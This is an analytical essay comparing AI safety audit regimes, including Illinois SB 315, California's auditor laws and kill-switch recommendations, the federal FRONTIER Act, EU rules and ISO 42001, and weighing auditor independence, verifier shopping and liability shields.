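The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party to check its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include writing, publishing and following a safety framework on ten subjects. The auditor must therefore check whether the framework covers all ten and whether the developer follows it.

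This is mostly a compliance review. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets almost no minimum for what the developer must commit to on each. For example, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could write that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful, and an auditor would have trouble finding a violation. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release. An auditor can confirm that the review took place, but the law doesn't require her to judge whether its conclusion was right.

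The law sets stricter requirements for the audit report, which must describe the method, the information the auditor reviewed, any material deviations and the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Researchers could have learned more from the audits they collected if New York City's hiring law had required as much.

Three provisions could weaken the audits. The developer can forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents, which would leave little for a second auditor to inspect. The developer can also redact the copies that the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive, so the officials who enforce the law might not see a finding about Model M's filters. And although the developer can't make the fee depend on the results, it chooses the auditor and can choose another one the next year.

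The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not specify a level of assurance. Few such standards exist for frontier AI, so one auditor might spend a month reading documents while another might rerun the developer's tests, and both could report that a company had "substantially complied".

The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which predates final passage, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek them. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, so the published finding may matter more than the fine.

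A bill in the New York State Senate would similarly provide for outside verifiers to check developers against their own frameworks.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from January 2029 only auditors on it may conduct "covered" AI audits in California. An audit is covered if it examines controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates independent verification organisations (IVOs) that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks.

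Both laws regulate auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited. Demand for audits comes from other laws and the market.

AB 1405 contains several safeguards that other industries adopted after failures. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Reports must state the limits of the audit and whether the client followed its internal safety standards, and auditors must keep their records for ten years. An inspector could use those records to check an audit years later, as the PCAOB does with audits of company accounts, but the state has not set up a similar inspection programme.

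SB 813 also requires the state to avoid duplicate work. An IVO may be able to reuse an audit that a company obtained for another purpose, after identifying what that audit left out. This would save money, but whether the reused audit is adequate depends largely on how carefully the IVO looks for gaps. If the IVO accepted a certificate for a company's management system as evidence about a model, it would repeat the confusion that the Schwartz Reisman Institute described.

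### California's November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order gave state agencies until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the register. Newsom also asked experts to consider stationing auditors inside AI laboratories, requiring outside verification of safety frameworks and requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch". The order did not require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

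The expert group's report came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent bodies test and verify systems during training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

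State standards would fix the main weakness in Illinois's law, which lets a company pass simply by keeping a weak promise. The recommendations would also give the state more control over auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies. The month before, Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work.

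Gujarat combined assigning auditors with adequate fees and repeat measurements, so assignment alone may not be enough. California's group proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund public computing for researchers. Unless the state also sets a minimum scope for each audit, the extra cost may lead companies to buy less auditing.

None of the recommendations are law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and CalMatters reports that Newsom has presented the recommendations as a blueprint for those bills.

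### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, a federal bill, is the most detailed attempt to combine the approaches. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, and the record showed no further action as of early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets requirements at two levels. A "large" developer, which has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, on terms similar to Illinois's. A "very large" developer, which has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, must also retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its framework,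 governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

The bill ties duties to spending as well as revenue, so it covers some laboratories that spend heavily but earn too little to meet Illinois's $500 million threshold. But a developer that spent $10 billion on a model and earned less than $50 million would avoid both kinds of review. This gap could matter if a company kept a powerful model for its own research.

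The adequacy review also covers models that only the developer's staff use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so even the compliance audit would check a company against those requirements as well as its own promises.

### How much risk is acceptable

Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

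The bill's definition is weaker than the British test for oil platforms. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion. The benefits are a hundred times as large, so the model passes. If an extra filter costing $10 million would halve the chance of disaster, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. A British regulator would insist on the filter, but the bill's definition would let the developer leave it out.

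To apply the test, an IVO would also have to estimate the benefits of a model that the public has not yet used and the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened. Nobody can forecast either well, and two competent IVOs could disagree by a factor of 100 on the chance of disaster.

Still, the definition is public, so people who think it too lenient can say what they would change, which they can't do when a certifier applies an unstated standard.

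### After an unfavourable report

An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the findings before officials saw them. The developer would have 14 days to say how it plans to respond to the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is enough. If the IVO later learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.

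The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer that refuses access, fails to respond or misrepresents what it has done. It sets no fine for releasing a model despite an unfavourable opinion. The Under Secretary's regulations could make corrections compulsory in some circumstances, but the bill does not specify which.

A release can be stopped only under a separate emergency power. An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend development, release or internal use. A first order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with each renewal requiring a new finding by the Secretary. Penalties reach $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

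Unlike certification, the FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government. An aircraft maker must show that its design complies before it receives a certificate, whereas an AI developer may proceed unless the government can support a finding of imminent danger. The evidence will often be inconclusive, which would prevent an aircraft from being certified but not a model from being sold.

The adequacy reviews would also start slowly. The government would have 180 days after the law passed to write the rules for IVOs. Once it issued the first suitable licence, the largest developers would have a year to retain an IVO. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the government issued that licence a year later, a developer could wait until January 2029 to retain an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that summer.

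### A federal floor that is also a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause is aimed at. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, the sponsors defend a single national standard that would cover a handful of companies but not smaller ones.

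The clause expressly covers any state requirement that a developer obtain certification or other approval before releasing a model. California's recommendation for compulsory independent testing would therefore probably fail if the bill became law. AB 1405 might survive, because it imposes duties on auditors instead of developers. A state shutdown power is harder to classify, since the clause doesn't mention one.

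Developers would benefit from one set of rules, and 50 different audits would waste the time of the few people qualified to do them. But nobody yet knows which kind of audit works for frontier AI. Illinois's audits could be compared with California's proposed standards, and a single federal scheme would rule out that comparison. If Congress wants uniformity, it could postpone the clause until the states' first audits have been published.

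### Two systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants, much as European law regulates medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself. Independent organizations called notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products, such as medical devices, that already needed their assessment.

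Much of this "certification" is therefore a declaration by the maker, as it was for most Energy Star products before 2011. An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, but no outside body issues a certificate.

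Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, which makes it close to a safety case. The developer must also use independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already judged safe or that it could not find qualified ones. The first exception resembles the comparison with an earlier device that American law allows, and it has the same weakness, since small increases in risk can add up over successive versions.

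The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, EU law gives a public office both the developer's argument and the power to act on it. But developers don't need the office to approve the argument before they release a model, so the office's influence depends on how quickly its staff can find a flaw.

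A small company that sells hiring software in Europe may need to complete a conformity assessment before its first sale, while the developer of the model behind the software only needs to have filed its documents. Although the model could cause more harm, the difference makes some sense given what assessors can do, because hiring software has a defined use and measurable errors, and a general model has neither.

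### Certified management, certified people

A company of any size can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, without new legislation. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. An accredited certifier checks that the management system is in place and in use, then returns for surveillance audits.

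Model M's developer could earn this certificate without the certifier testing the filters, so it is mainly useful to a customer who wants to know whether a supplier is organised.

In a roadmap published in September 2025, the British government proposed a group of experts and industry bodies to draw up a code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assurance work requires, as steps towards a professional certification or registration scheme for the people who do it. The government judged the field too immature for certifying assurance methods or accrediting whole firms. Starting with people seems right, since accreditors can't judge whether an auditor applied a method properly before anyone has agreed on the method. But training assessors isn't enough, since in Gujarat the same audit firms were more honest under the reformed system.

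### Promises by the developers

At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on site. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. An on-site evaluator could see a filter change on the day it happened and question the engineer who made it, so configuration drift would be much less of a problem than it is for an evaluator who visits once a year.

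These promises are also claims that an outsider might want to check. To be auditable, they would have to state which systems the evaluators can see, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company can remove them. Embedded evaluators also work every day beside the people they are judging. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, so a company that wants its evaluators to stay sceptical should let someone else choose them and replace them regularly.

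### Licensed private regulators

The idea behind IVOs is older than the current bills. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes. The government would monitor the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

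Hadfield and Clark point out that governments write rules slowly and struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, whereas a private regulator could pay competitive salaries and change its methods in a week. Hadfield later served on the California expert group that recommended licensing auditors, so the group's recommendation is not independent support for her idea.

Fathom, a non-profit organisation, has promoted a version of the model called independent verification, and it welcomed the FRONTIER Act. It says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier laboratories. The versions now in law and in Congress differ from the original in which companies, if any, must buy oversight. Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy it. The FRONTIER Act would require this only of the very largest, and California's SB 813 leaves the decision to the company.

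Scholl, a critic of the model, objects that developers will choose lenient verifiers. Suppose five licensed verifiers each have an independent 20% chance of being willing to pass a particular unsound developer. If the government assigns one at random, the developer has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can approach all five before hiring one, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one that will pass it. Credit ratings of mortgage securities went wrong partly because issuers could shop around for a lenient agency in this way.

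The FRONTIER Act contains two answers to Scholl. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. The Under Secretary can also order an additional assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill does not require the same IVO to carry it out, so the government could use these assessments much as the researchers in Gujarat used repeat readings.

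The second answer is stronger than the first. A licence is at risk only if someone discovers that a verified model was unsafe, and a rare catastrophic risk can remain hidden for years. Hadfield and Clark's market has the same problem, because a government can count workplace accidents but not disasters that have not happened. Repeat assessments would catch a careless or dishonest IVO without waiting for a disaster, though not a flaw that every available method misses.

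The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has set out eight conditions for outside assessment to work. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the main ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as too narrow to change much. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluators still struggle to measure what they intend to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

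The concern about scope applies to the FRONTIER Act and SB 315. Both define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a model that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, could fall outside the review. A narrow scope is defensible because it lets a few experts concentrate on the worst outcomes, but the public may not realise that a "verified" developer has been verified only for those outcomes.

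### The case for government review

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the most powerful developers would have to submit their models for testing before releasing them.

A government tester can use classified knowledge and does not depend on developers for business. It is also accountable to the public, at least in principle, if it lets a bad model through. Still, requiring developers to submit a model for testing is weaker than requiring the model to pass. The government would also need a standard for judging the results before it could use them to refuse a release.

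The main argument against government review is that the government may lack the capacity to do it well, as the FAA did when it oversaw the 737 MAX. An energy department with 20 overworked testers might do no better than a good private IVO. Political pressure could also affect the results, since a government that wants its country to lead in AI has reason to be lenient.

The two options are compatible. Stein and colleagues recommend that private IVOs leave the most sensitive tests to government staff, who could also repeat a sample of the IVOs' work. The FRONTIER Act already lets officials obtain unredacted reports and supporting material on request. Its main omission is that it doesn't require them to do so.

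### When an audit becomes a shield

A favourable audit opinion informs readers, who may disagree with it. If a court must also treat the audited company more leniently because of that opinion, the opinion starts to work like a certificate.

Illinois and California differ on how much legal protection an audit gives a developer. Illinois keeps existing legal duties and remedies, so a favourable audit gives the developer no special protection. Under California's SB 813, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. Mondaq calls that phrase unclear but expects that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An earlier version of the bill offered companies stronger protection.

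Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and a favourable opinion would halve that chance. The opinion would save the developer $10 million a year on average, many times the cost of the basic audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. The developer would be paying mainly for the favourable conclusion. A report that listed three serious doubts could be more useful to the public but worth much less to the developer.

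Companies would also find it harder to operate without the opinion. Mondaq advises investors to look into a company with no record of an audit, and insurers could take the same view. A legally voluntary audit might then become a practical condition of doing business, with a private firm deciding who meets it.

Some incentive is reasonable, since few developers would volunteer for a thorough audit that could only be used against them. California's cautious wording lets an injured person argue that the audit was shallow or covered the wrong risk. But if courts gave developers credit for any audit, whatever it found, developers could buy the cheapest one.

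The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers (IVOs) from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Plaintiffs could sue only for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be found guilty of such misconduct. Developers would get no similar immunity.

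A firm that earns a few million dollars from an assessment can't insure itself against a disaster that costs billions, so without this protection there might be no IVOs. But victims of an AI disaster could not sue an IVO for negligence, however careless it had been, whereas patients with PIP implants could sue TÜV Rheinland. The threat of losing its licence would have to deter an IVO from carelessness on its own.

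Legislators could limit developers' legal protection to the specific claim an auditor checked. If an auditor confirmed, at a stated level of assurance, that Model M's filters had withstood 30 published attack methods, the developer could use the auditor's opinion in a case about one of those methods. The opinion would not protect the developer if the attacker had used a new method or the developer had changed the filters since the audit.
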